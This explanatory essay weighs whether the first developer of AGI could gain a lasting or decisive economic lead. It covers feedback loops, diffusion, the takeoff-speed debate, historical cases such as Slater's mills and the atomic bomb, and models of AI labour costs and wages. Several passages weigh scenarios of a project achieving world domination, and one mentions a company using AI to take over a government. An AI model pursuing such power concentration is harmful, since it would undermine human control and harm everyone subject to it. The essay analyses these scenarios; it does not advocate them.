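# Could the first developer of AGI gain a decisive economic advantage?

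## What it would mean for a lead in AGI to become decisive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the economically valuable work that people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and one company or country may succeed before the rest. Economists and security analysts disagree about how much a head start would be worth. Some think the first developer would have some very profitable years before rivals copied the technology and caught up. Others think it would use its early gains so quickly that the gap would keep growing until rivals could no longer close it.

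These expectations shape policy before anyone has AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn the United States about an all-out race between states, which they trace to the belief that the first state with AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that the advantage would come by itself, because a state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and could sometimes fail.

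### The loop, and two doubts about it

The economic argument for a lasting lead starts from a feedback loop. A developer with AGI can sell AI labour, meaning work done by AI systems that would otherwise need a person, and spend the income on chips, data centres and electricity. With more computing power, it can run more AI at once and train better AI, which does more work or more valuable work and so brings in more income to spend on computing power. If a lead widens because of the lead itself, with no further outside help, the process is called snowballing.

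AI companies already describe their business in these terms. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a cycle in which computing power yields better models, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power. She reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. The two rose together, but three yearly figures are too few to show which drove the other. Product revenue alone does not fund this growth. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), published six months later, Friar lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as supports for the company's growth.

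The loop may not be profitable, because an AI system that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now. The break-even cost is what a person would cost to do the same work at equal quality. A developer whose AI labour costs more than that has little to sell and no surplus to spend on chips. The two are easier to compare if AI labour is counted in AI workers, where one AI worker is the amount of running AI that does one full-time person's work. The cost of an AI worker includes more than the price of running the model. OpenAI says the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, which includes time, retries, human oversight and errors.

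The other doubt is that rivals may run the same loop. Technology spreads through copying, trade, leaks, spying and independent discovery, a process economists call diffusion. Even a little information can set it off. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, which included a chart of how performance rose with computing power, was enough to make it much easier for others to build similar systems.

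How far the loop reaches also depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) limits its definition to economically useful cognitive work. The difference matters because an AI that does only cognitive work could design a chip factory, but its owner would still have to hire people to build it or buy a share in an existing one. Forethought's argument about growth assumes that AI and robots have taken over physical labour as well.

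### Being ahead and pulling ahead

If a leader produces 100 a year and a follower produces 50, and both economies grow by 3% a year, then after 24 years they will produce about 203 and 102. The gap between them will have doubled, from 50 to about 102, but the leader will still be twice as large as the follower. That ratio widens only if the leader grows faster, so running the loop does not widen it when the follower's loop runs at the same speed.

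The leader's and follower's growth rates can differ by a fixed amount, or each can depend on the size of the economy. The table gives the ratio of leader to follower in three invented cases. In the last case, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the leader starts at 3% a year and the follower at 1.5%.

| Year | Both grow 3% | Leader 5%, follower 3% | Growth rate proportional to size |
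|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 11.0 |

After ten years, the ratio is about the same in the second and third cases. But the second case takes about two hundred years to reach a ratio of 100, while the third reaches it in year 33. The third case is superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time. Its formula makes the leader's output infinite a few months later, which is impossible, so some physical or technical limit would have to slow growth before then. Forethought relies on this kind of growth to argue that one country could outgrow the world, and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up by much.

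A first-mover advantage is a temporary head start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a much stronger term, decisive strategic advantage, in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has this advantage when its lead in technology and other means is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The power required depends on the opposition. Pablo points out in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

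*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, proposed an economic counterpart. The developer, country or bloc that has AGI first (the leader) has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy keeps widening the gap in productivity and income between it and the one behind it (the follower). The feedback eases the leader's constraints and tightens the follower's. Without a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower can then restore the balance soon enough to matter strategically.

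Under this definition, the size of a lead does not determine whether it is decisive. A leader just 5% richer than the follower has a decisive advantage if feedback raises the income ratio every year and the follower cannot interrupt it, while a leader with ten times the follower's income has only a first-mover advantage if the ratio is falling and will go on falling. The definition also refers to strategically relevant timescales, and few governments would worry about the two-hundred-year divergence in the table. Sytsma separates the capacity to dominate from any intention to do so. Because he measures income, a decisive economic advantage need not bring military superiority, although he allows that the economic advantage could follow from a decisive strategic advantage or grow from more modest beginnings. Forethought considers the reverse order, in which a country first outgrows all others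 and thereby gains a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

### What could make growth rates differ

Lower costs are one possibility. If the leader's AI does a given job for less than the follower's, the leader keeps more of the revenue from each sale and can reinvest more. AI can help lower its own costs. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped optimise the software that serves its models to customers, cutting serving costs by 20%. A single saving of that size gives the leader a one-time gain. It changes the growth rate only if the leader continues to find such savings, and does so faster than the follower.

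Faster research could help make a lead in AGI decisive. Better AI may speed up the work of making still better AI. In the extreme case, called a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considers a world in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful systems. He says it is unclear whether such a world would last, but that their temporary lead might be "parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones.

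Even if two developers have equal costs and research, one that puts half of its income into data centres will outgrow one that puts in a tenth, provided customers pay to use the new capacity. A lead can also widen because something holds the follower back. In his essay, Amodei defends American export controls on advanced chips on the ground that only well-enforced controls can keep China from getting the millions of chips he expects the most powerful AI to require. A gap that grows only because of such controls is not snowballing, since it depends on a government decision that could be reversed. The controls could still give a snowballing lead time to start.

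Diffusion works against all of this by raising followers' growth rates. Copying is easier than discovering, which helped Japan and China to grow much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. A leader in AGI would therefore need a growth advantage larger than the follower's gain from imitation. However, equal models are weak evidence that a race is even. Sytsma points out in a shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that rivals can match the quality of the leader's models and still fall behind in income, because a good model does not give them the leader's data centres or its experience of using AI throughout an economy.

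### A company, a country or a bloc

People usually ask whether a company could gain a decisive advantage, and a company starts from a very small base. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, records an early estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. In 2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) reached about twenty times that budget. A company of that size would still need about a 500-fold rise on the original estimate, and more on Christiano's.

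A company mainly lacks physical capital (the factories, machines and power stations that AI labour would need) and freedom from the government where it operates. A state that saw one firm gathering industrial power on a national scale would have strong security reasons to step in. In Forethought's assessment, a company does have one advantage, which is that it can act as a single body and so refuse sales that would help others catch up.

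A country has the factories and makes the laws, but it is not self-sufficient. No country can make advanced semiconductors alone without a severe loss of output at first. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, already knows. A country also doesn't act as a single agent. American AI firms would compete to sell their services abroad, and those sales would transfer much of the technology to other countries. To stop them, the government would have to accept a smaller national income now in exchange for a larger share of the world's income later.

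A bloc of countries can be self-sufficient more easily than a single country can. The United States and its allies produce more than half of world output, according to Forethought, and they hold far more of the semiconductor supply chain than any one member does. But the bloc may split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join unless a common ideology or binding commitment holds the bloc together.

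One of the three cases can hold without the others. Suppose several American companies have AGI and compete to sell its labour to German manufacturers. Competition drives the price down, and the German firms that own the factories may capture most of the gain. The United States then leads in AGI, but none of its AI companies grows rich from it. Most of the formal work, including Sytsma's simulation of a leader and a follower, deals with countries or blocs, and applying a result about countries to a company requires further argument.

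### What kinds of evidence exist

No study observes AGI, so all the evidence is indirect. Some of it is historical. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) answers the objection that AI will advance gradually and across many projects, leaving none far ahead, with what he calls an argument by analogy to historical cases. Economic theory helps explain who keeps the profits from an invention. Growth models and simulations can represent AGI directly, but only by assuming it exists. Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and works reliably, then varies the other quantities over wide ranges because nobody knows their values. CNAS also assumes AGI and calls its own method informed speculation. Tests of what AI work costs, company accounts and records of how quickly rivals catch up all concern existing systems, which still need human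 supervision and cannot yet do most physical work.

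## The argument from history: hoarded inventions and leads that faded

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the leading AI project could dominate all the others. His answer depends on how the gap between projects compares with the length of the take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence (intellectual ability far beyond any person's). Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If take-off lasts three weeks, the leader has superintelligence before the follower starts its own take-off, and may be able to stop the follower from finishing. If take-off lasts twenty years, the two projects go through almost all of it at the same time.

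Bostrom thinks the leader could win even if take-off is not fast. He expects progress to accelerate after what he calls the crossover, the point at which the AI starts to do most of the work of improving itself. A leader that passes this point first speeds up while the follower still relies on outside help. Grace points out that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving about as fast. On this account, a leader can't get far ahead until it has passed the crossover, and its advantage then depends on how long it takes a follower to pass it too.

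### Progress spread over many projects

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one project could get so far ahead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of the scenario he rejects. A small team with tiny resources by world standards finds a powerful new design for AI, and within days or months its system is better at inventing or stealing than the rest of the world combined. Hanson likens this to a comic-book super-villain plot. He argues that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance, and algorithms had improved mainly because hardware did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also cites research finding that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with only an occasional big one. A team that finds a small improvement first is only slightly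 ahead.

Events since 2016 support only part of Hanson's argument. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It made far more than a modest difference, but because Google published it, OpenAI and others could build on it, and Google got no lasting monopoly. Hanson's argument is also about a small team, and it applies less well to a company that already owns a large share of the world's AI chips.

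Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be a copy of a human brain running on a computer. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander considers Hanson's position less relevant now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and names Paul Christiano as the main defender of gradual progress since then. Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world and affect economic growth and military power nearly as much. He therefore expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now. In that scenario, by the time one project has the most powerful AI, its rivals would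 have systems almost as good and years of experience using them.

Christiano did allow for an exception, though he thought it unlikely. In the discussion that Grace led, he considered a company whose share of the world's resources suddenly jumps from 0.01% to 90% because its one asset, a capacity for AI research, has become far more valuable than everything else. The change would have to be fast and take other investors by surprise, since otherwise they would buy into AI research first.

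Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a sudden take-off, responded to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it will have nearly the same effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly and so should improve it more steadily. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because Christiano does not explain how ability depends on design. If Yudkowsky is right, a follower that lacks one important idea could be almost powerless against the leader, even if it finds that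 idea a few months later.

### How a small lead might be enough

Kokotajlo tried to show that a single project could dominate even if Christiano is right about gradual progress. He assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Under that assumption, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

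Kokotajlo starts with military power. He imagines rating countries on their ability to make war, much as Elo ratings rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and he guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. His examples include the iron-hulled steamships that had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and the small, technically advanced countries that conquered large empires.

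Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and the ratings are his own guesses. The colonial cases are also ambiguous. In Grace's discussion, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of the defenders and that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AGI could recruit human allies in the same way. That may be true, but it means the conquests do not show what technology alone can do.

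If change is 10 times faster than in the industrial era, 3 years bring as much of it as 30 years did then, and if it is 100 times faster, 0.3 years (about four months) are enough. Kokotajlo therefore concludes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would allow conquest. But a leader with a four-month advantage in weapons design must also build the weapons and put them into service within four months. If factories speed up less than research does, the necessary lead is longer.

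Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how one project could get that far ahead. Each project makes inventions at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use its own secrets and everything that others have published. Suppose, for illustration, that many open projects together publish 500 inventions a year, while the leader makes 12 a year and its closest rival makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. After five years, the open projects can use 2,500 inventions, the rival 2,550 and the leader 2,560. The leader has made only about 2% of all the inventions, yet it can use more of them than anyone else, and its lead over the rival grows by two a year. Kokotajlo uses this model to answer the objection that a project could pull ahead only by inventing more than the rest of the world.

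The model works only if secrets stay secret. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times more frequent, because they depend on people and institutions that would change much less than the technology. He admits he is not confident about this.

The leader must also fund itself without selling anything that rivals could copy. Kokotajlo thought it could live on outside money for about five years, citing DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, which was losing roughly a billion dollars a year in 2019. Christiano objected that selling technology funds more research, so a project that refuses to sell would fall behind those that do. In an economy growing very quickly, even a rich backer would soon be poor compared with the investors in projects that sell. Companies can partly avoid this problem by selling access to a model while keeping the model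 itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now. A government can also fund a secret project by taxing the growing economy, which a company cannot do.

In the scenario Kokotajlo finds most plausible, the leading AI companies stop publishing, and the first is a year ahead of the second. Leaks and sales then cut its lead to six months. If change is 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial era, those six months are equivalent to 5 to 50 years of that era, not the 15 to 150 he gives. The lead would reach his threshold of 30 years only if change were at least 60 times faster.

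Weaker projects could also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo replies that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to hold together than a trade embargo, because research depends on a few gifted people who talk face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would become the new leading project. The first reply is weak if AI progress depends mainly on computing power, which partners can pool by contract. The second supports only the claim that some group could dominate, and people who worry about a single company aren't worried about a coalition of most of the world's AI developers.

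### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in inventions with a lead in time. The table illustrates the difference with hypothetical numbers for a leader with 30 secret inventions.

| | Industrial-era pace | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| New inventions open to everyone each year | 10 | 100 |
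| Lead needed for conquest, in years | 30 | 3 |
| Lead needed for conquest, in inventions | 300 | 300 |
| Lead the leader has, in years | 3 | 0.3 |

Faster progress cuts the lead the leader needs from 30 years to 3. The original argument includes this effect but omits that faster progress also shortens the lead the leader has, because followers now get 30 new inventions in about four months. The leader has a tenth of the lead it needs at either rate of progress.

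The result changes if the leader makes most of its progress itself. Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If every project relied only on its own inventions, a three-year lead would stay the same length as progress sped up, and at ten times the old pace it would be long enough to give a decisive advantage. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, those ideas speed up both projects, like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. The leader's advantage therefore depends on the share of relevant progress that happens inside its own project. Kokotajlo guesses that a 30% share in one company at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably be enough.

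Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would allow conquest and that such leads are fairly common in technology. He also lists forces that could lengthen a lead. A company known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, its users supply it with data, and it can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. But he now thinks these forces would need to be very strong to overcome the automatic shrinking of the lead. One commenter suggested that secrets would be easier to keep than in the past, since spying would speed up less than research. Kokotajlo agreed that this helps the leader but did not know whether it helps enough.

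Kokotajlo and Christiano turned out to disagree less about countries than they had thought. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He rejected the idea only for smaller groups such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that a company could use AI to take over a government through lobbying and political campaigns instead of fighting it.

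### Leads that faded

Britain tried to hoard the inventions of the Industrial Revolution. In 1719 Parliament made it illegal to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and from 1774 it banned exports of machinery for making cotton and linen. Both policies failed. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machines from memory. By the end of 1790 they were running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the original design. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the last restrictions on machinery in 1843.

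A gap of 21 years is long, but nobody can tell how much of it the bans caused, since American mills also lacked skilled mechanics. Dividing it by Kokotajlo's factor of 10 to 100 gives between two and a half months and two years. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would keep secrets better than Britain did, because a whole economy has far more people and places to steal from. However, Slater could take only what he remembered, and he still had to build the machines. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so a single theft could give a rival the finished product, if the rival had enough chips to run it. Britain's share of world output kept rising for decades as its machines spread abroad, so losing the secrets did not immediately end its economic lead.

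The atomic bomb is a better case for secrecy. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. As Kokotajlo points out, the Soviet Union took those four years even though it had spies inside the American project. The same conversion turns four years into between two weeks and five months.

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. Bostrom thinks it had a decisive strategic advantage but judged the moral, political and human toll of a nuclear war too high. Participants in Grace's discussion were less sure that it had one. One doubted that a few atomic bombs would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived losing a huge amount of territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, no small group within it could easily have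 done so. The bomb also had no customers and brought in no income to pay for more bombs, so the United States could not have extended its lead by reinvesting revenue, as an AI developer might.

Warships show how quickly a close rival can respond to a new weapon. HMS *Dreadnought*, one of Kokotajlo's examples, made every older battleship obsolete when it entered service in 1906. Britain could then have defeated the navies of thirty years before, but Germany, its close rival, had a comparable ship in service by 1909, only three years later.

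For most countries, technology arrives much more slowly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. They attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption. The average delay is longer than the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo thought sufficient for conquest, but it includes many poor countries that no leader would count as rivals. A leader's advantage is limited by the delay of its fastest follower, which was much shorter in the British and American cases. The study also measures when a country began using a technology, and a country can use imported machines for decades without being able to make them.

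Competition between companies is a closer parallel to the usual question about AGI. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the management researchers Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified several ways the first company in a market can stay ahead. It can learn from experience, patent its technology, take scarce resources first, and win customers who would find it costly to switch. But later entrants can copy the pioneer for less than the original cost, wait until it is clear what customers want, and move to a newer technology while the pioneer is still committed to the old one. An AI leader could buy up chips and sites with enough electricity before its rivals did, but it would also pay to discover training methods that others could then use.

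The balance between these forces depends a good deal on which companies a researcher counts. Early studies found that pioneers kept large market shares, but often left out pioneers that had gone out of business. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis corrected for this in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), which traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through historical records. They found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that led their markets early on, which had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, did much better in the long run.

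### What the cases leave out

The historical examples in the AI debate have the same selection problem. Kokotajlo's list contains weapons that transformed war and small forces that conquered empires, but nobody has counted the new weapons and attempted conquests that achieved little. The British bans and the Soviet bomb are also famous partly because the follower caught up. The cases show that large leads have occurred and that close rivals have often ended them within a few years or decades, but they are not enough to estimate a probability such as 30%.

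The analogy also assumes that leaders and followers would differ in the same way as in the past. Slater's mill employed the same kind of workers as an English one, and Soviet physicists thought as fast as American physicists. A follower without AGI would have to catch up using human engineers, while the leader could use large numbers of AI systems, some perhaps much faster than people, to work on the next improvement. More of the progress would then happen inside the leading project, which is the condition for a lead to last under Kokotajlo's corrected model. If the follower obtained a copy of the AI, it would have the same kind of workforce, and the remaining difference would be how many AI workers each side could afford to run.

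## Why the cost of AI labour matters

The number of AI workers a developer can afford to run depends on what each one costs and what each one earns. The cost of hiring a person limits those earnings. A firm that needs a year of accounting won't pay more for AI than it would for an accountant who does the work equally well. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* states the general rule that businesses use whichever combination of machines and people costs them least. For example, nobody hires people to multiply numbers, because a smartphone does it billions of times faster for about a five-thousandth of a person's wage.

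The same rule counts against AGI if it is expensive. Suppose an AI worker costs $120,000 a year and a person who does the same job costs $100,000. The developer can charge at most $100,000 a year for the work, so it loses at least $20,000 a year on each AI worker. Even with the best technology, it can't start the loop in which income buys more computing power unless somebody else covers its losses.

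### Where the objection comes from

The idea that wages limit what a machine can earn is much older than computers. In a chapter on machinery added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, Ricardo described machinery and labour as constant competitors and observed that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour rises", meaning until wages rise. Marx copied out the remark and commented that the machine is therefore a way to prevent wages from rising, as the blog commentary *Theories of Surplus Value, Part II, Chapter 18* (2018) notes.

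Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he announced in 1998, puts the point into a formal model. Computers are at first too expensive to replace people, so nobody builds intelligent machines. Investors start to build them once a worker's wage covers the cost of owning a computer that could do the job. This cost includes interest and the value the computer loses as prices fall. At 5% interest, with prices halving every two years, a $100,000 computer has to bring in about $40,000 in a year, and nearly $35,000 of that only makes up for the fall in price. After the threshold, growth in Hanson's example jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year. The model treats the world economy as a whole and does not distinguish a leader from followers.

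Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* puts the threshold at the point where human-level AI sells for less than the present value of a comparable person's future work. It also describes an AI that earns money, for example as an accountant, and buys better hardware every year. Most of the AI's improvement would come from the chip industry's general progress. Only when the AI could match that progress alone would it make sense for it to stop trading and build up its own capacity. Kokotajlo's corrected argument also requires much of the progress to happen inside the leading project.

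*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises an argument Sandberg made with Carl Shulman that an early AI take-off would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. One reason is the price of hardware. If AGI software arrives while computers are expensive, its owner can run only a few copies, whereas the same software arriving decades later could run on millions of cheap machines.

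Toby Ord applied the objection to the feedback loop. Developers used to improve AI mainly through bigger training runs, which are expensive once but leave each later answer fairly cheap. Since o1, they have also let models use more computing power on each question. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that human-level AI produced by bigger training runs might cost much less than human labour, so its profits could start the loop. But using ten times as much computing power on a task can make it up to ten times as expensive. After enough of these increases, the first human-level AI could for a while cost more than the people it matches. Ord published a first version of the argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025).

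High running costs also limit how many copies of an AGI its developer can run, which would reduce its earnings. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that a developer could run millions of copies of a new model at once on the chips that trained it. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, the same chips could run only tens of thousands. High running costs also make the model less worth stealing or copying, because a rival would still have to pay to run it.

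Ord admits that "human-level" is a rough idea, since AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. He suggests asking, for a particular job, whether the first AI to do it better than people will cost more or less than the job pays. An AI worker costing $250,000 a year would be too expensive to replace an accountant paid $100,000, but could replace a lawyer paid $400,000. Expensive AGI would therefore sell first in the best-paid work, where there are fewer jobs to fill. In *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes an Nvidia executive who says the executive's team already spends far more on computing than on staff, though the computing may do work that the staff could not.

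### How fast a fleet of AI workers could grow

Suppose a developer owns N AI workers and spends everything they earn on more of them. Four quantities determine how fast the fleet grows:

- w is the yearly cost of the person each AI worker replaces, which is also the most the developer can charge.
- m is the yearly cost of running an AI worker, including electricity and supervision.
- K is the price of the hardware for one AI worker.
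- d is the share of the hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

In a year, the fleet earns N(w − m) after running costs. That buys N(w − m)/K new AI workers, while the developer loses dN old ones. Dividing the net gain by N gives the growth rate:

g = (w − m)/K − d

If the developer reinvests continuously, the fleet doubles in 0.69/g years. The table uses illustrative values of $100,000 for w, $5,000 for m and 25% for d. The second column is the running cost plus the yearly loss of hardware, m + dK.

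| Hardware per AI worker (K) | Yearly cost of an AI worker | Growth rate | What happens to the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $17,500 | 165% | Doubles in about 5 months |
| $200,000 | $55,000 | 22.5% | Doubles in about 3 years |
| $380,000 | $100,000 | 0% | Stays the same size |
| $1,000,000 | $255,000 | −15.5% | Halves in about 4.5 years |

The fleet stops growing when an AI worker costs as much per year as a person, which is the break-even cost. Growth is still slow when AI workers are only somewhat cheaper than people. In the second row, an AI worker costs little more than half as much as a person, and the fleet takes three years to double. Doubling in a few months requires AI labour that is several times cheaper than human labour.

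The formula leaves out the cost of research and training. If the developer spends half of its net income on them, the fleet in the first row takes a year to double instead of five months, and the fleet in the second row slowly shrinks. Human checking can be another large cost. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of automating work to fall exponentially while people's capacity to verify the results remains limited. If checking each AI worker's output takes a fifth of a $100,000 employee's time, m rises by $20,000, and the hardware price at which the fleet stops growing falls from $380,000 to $300,000. Cheaper chips would not reduce this checking cost.

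Other factors left out of the calculation would help the developer. Investors can pay for hardware that the fleet's earnings don't yet cover, and hardware may become cheaper. If K in the second row fell from $200,000 to $100,000, the fleet would double every year.

The least realistic assumption is that w and K stay constant while the fleet grows. A fleet that doubles every five months goes from 100,000 AI workers to 100 million in a little over four years. That many workers would push down wages in the jobs they took, and buying their hardware would push up the price of chips.

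### Why cheap AI does not by itself widen a lead

A lower cost of AI labour increases the first-mover advantage because the leader grows faster before a follower starts. Once it starts, a follower with the same costs grows just as quickly. Suppose both begin with fleets of the same size, but the leader begins six months earlier. If hardware costs $50,000 per AI worker, the leader has 2.3 times as many AI workers as the follower when the follower starts. At $200,000, it has only 1.1 times as many. In both cases, the ratio then stays constant as long as the two have the same costs and reinvest the same share of their income.

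The ratio of the leader's fleet of AI workers to the follower's keeps growing if the follower's costs are higher. Suppose the follower pays $60,000 for the hardware of one AI worker and the leader pays $50,000, perhaps because the follower's software needs a fifth more computing power to do the same job. The leader's fleet then grows at 165% a year and the follower's at 133%, so the ratio doubles every 2.2 years. The same 20% difference matters much less when AI is expensive. If the follower pays $240,000 and the leader $200,000, the ratio takes almost nine years to double. In either case, the lead reinforces itself only if being ahead keeps the leader's costs lower.

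### How the cap moves as AI labour becomes plentiful

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why wages could fall. Deploying AGI that can also do physical work is like adding a huge number of workers to the economy. In a standard model, output is ALᵃKᵇ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, and K is all other capital, such as factories and railways. The wage equals the extra output from one more worker, aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as labour increases, unless capital or technology grows enough to make up for it.

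If a is 0.6 and the labour supply rises tenfold while everything else stays the same, the wage falls by about 60%. A $100,000 job then pays about $40,000. If hardware costs $50,000 per AI worker, the fleet now takes 19 months to double instead of five, and if hardware costs $200,000, the fleet shrinks. But if other capital also rises tenfold and b is 0.4, the wage returns to $100,000. The outcome depends on how quickly AGI can help build factories and improve technology. Epoch AI expects these gains to support wages for some years but not indefinitely, because land and energy are limited and technology can't improve forever. It guesses there is about a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years.

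Some economists reply that people would always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, namely the work where AI outperforms them least. Epoch AI accepts this but points out that it only guarantees that both sides benefit from trade. It doesn't keep wages above any particular level, so it doesn't stop the price of AI labour from falling either.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would settle. In his model, an economy consists of many kinds of work, each of which people or computers can do. AGI means that some finite amount of computing power is enough for any of them. That amount may be very large, so AGI makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile. Restrepo then assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit, and computers eventually take on all the work that growth depends on. He calls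 this bottleneck work, and it might include producing energy and advancing science. People may keep some supplementary work, such as hospitality, that the economy can grow without.

At that point, a worker is worth as much as the computing power he or she saves. Suppose the computing power needed to do an engineer's job could produce $60,000 a year in some other use. An employer will then pay an engineer up to $60,000 a year, because above that, using the computers costs less. Restrepo writes the wage as A × CEU, where A is the output from one unit of computing power and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the number of units needed for the most computationally demanding work the person can do. When only people do a certain kind of supplementary work, they earn less than this, because otherwise employers would automate it.

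So the value of computing power now determines the wage, and the wage that existed before AI no longer caps what AI labour can earn. Restrepo shows that if skills and computing power are the only scarce inputs, workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Otherwise, the economy could produce more by letting some of them work as they did before, in a zone without AGI. Epoch AI reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, largely because it includes fixed resources such as land, for which workers in the zone would have to compete with AI. Restrepo acknowledges this limit but thinks AGI would also increase the supply of land and energy. Both agree that wages would make up a shrinking share of total income. In Restrepo's model, the rest goes to whoever owns the computing power, so a developer that rents all of its chips may keep little of it.

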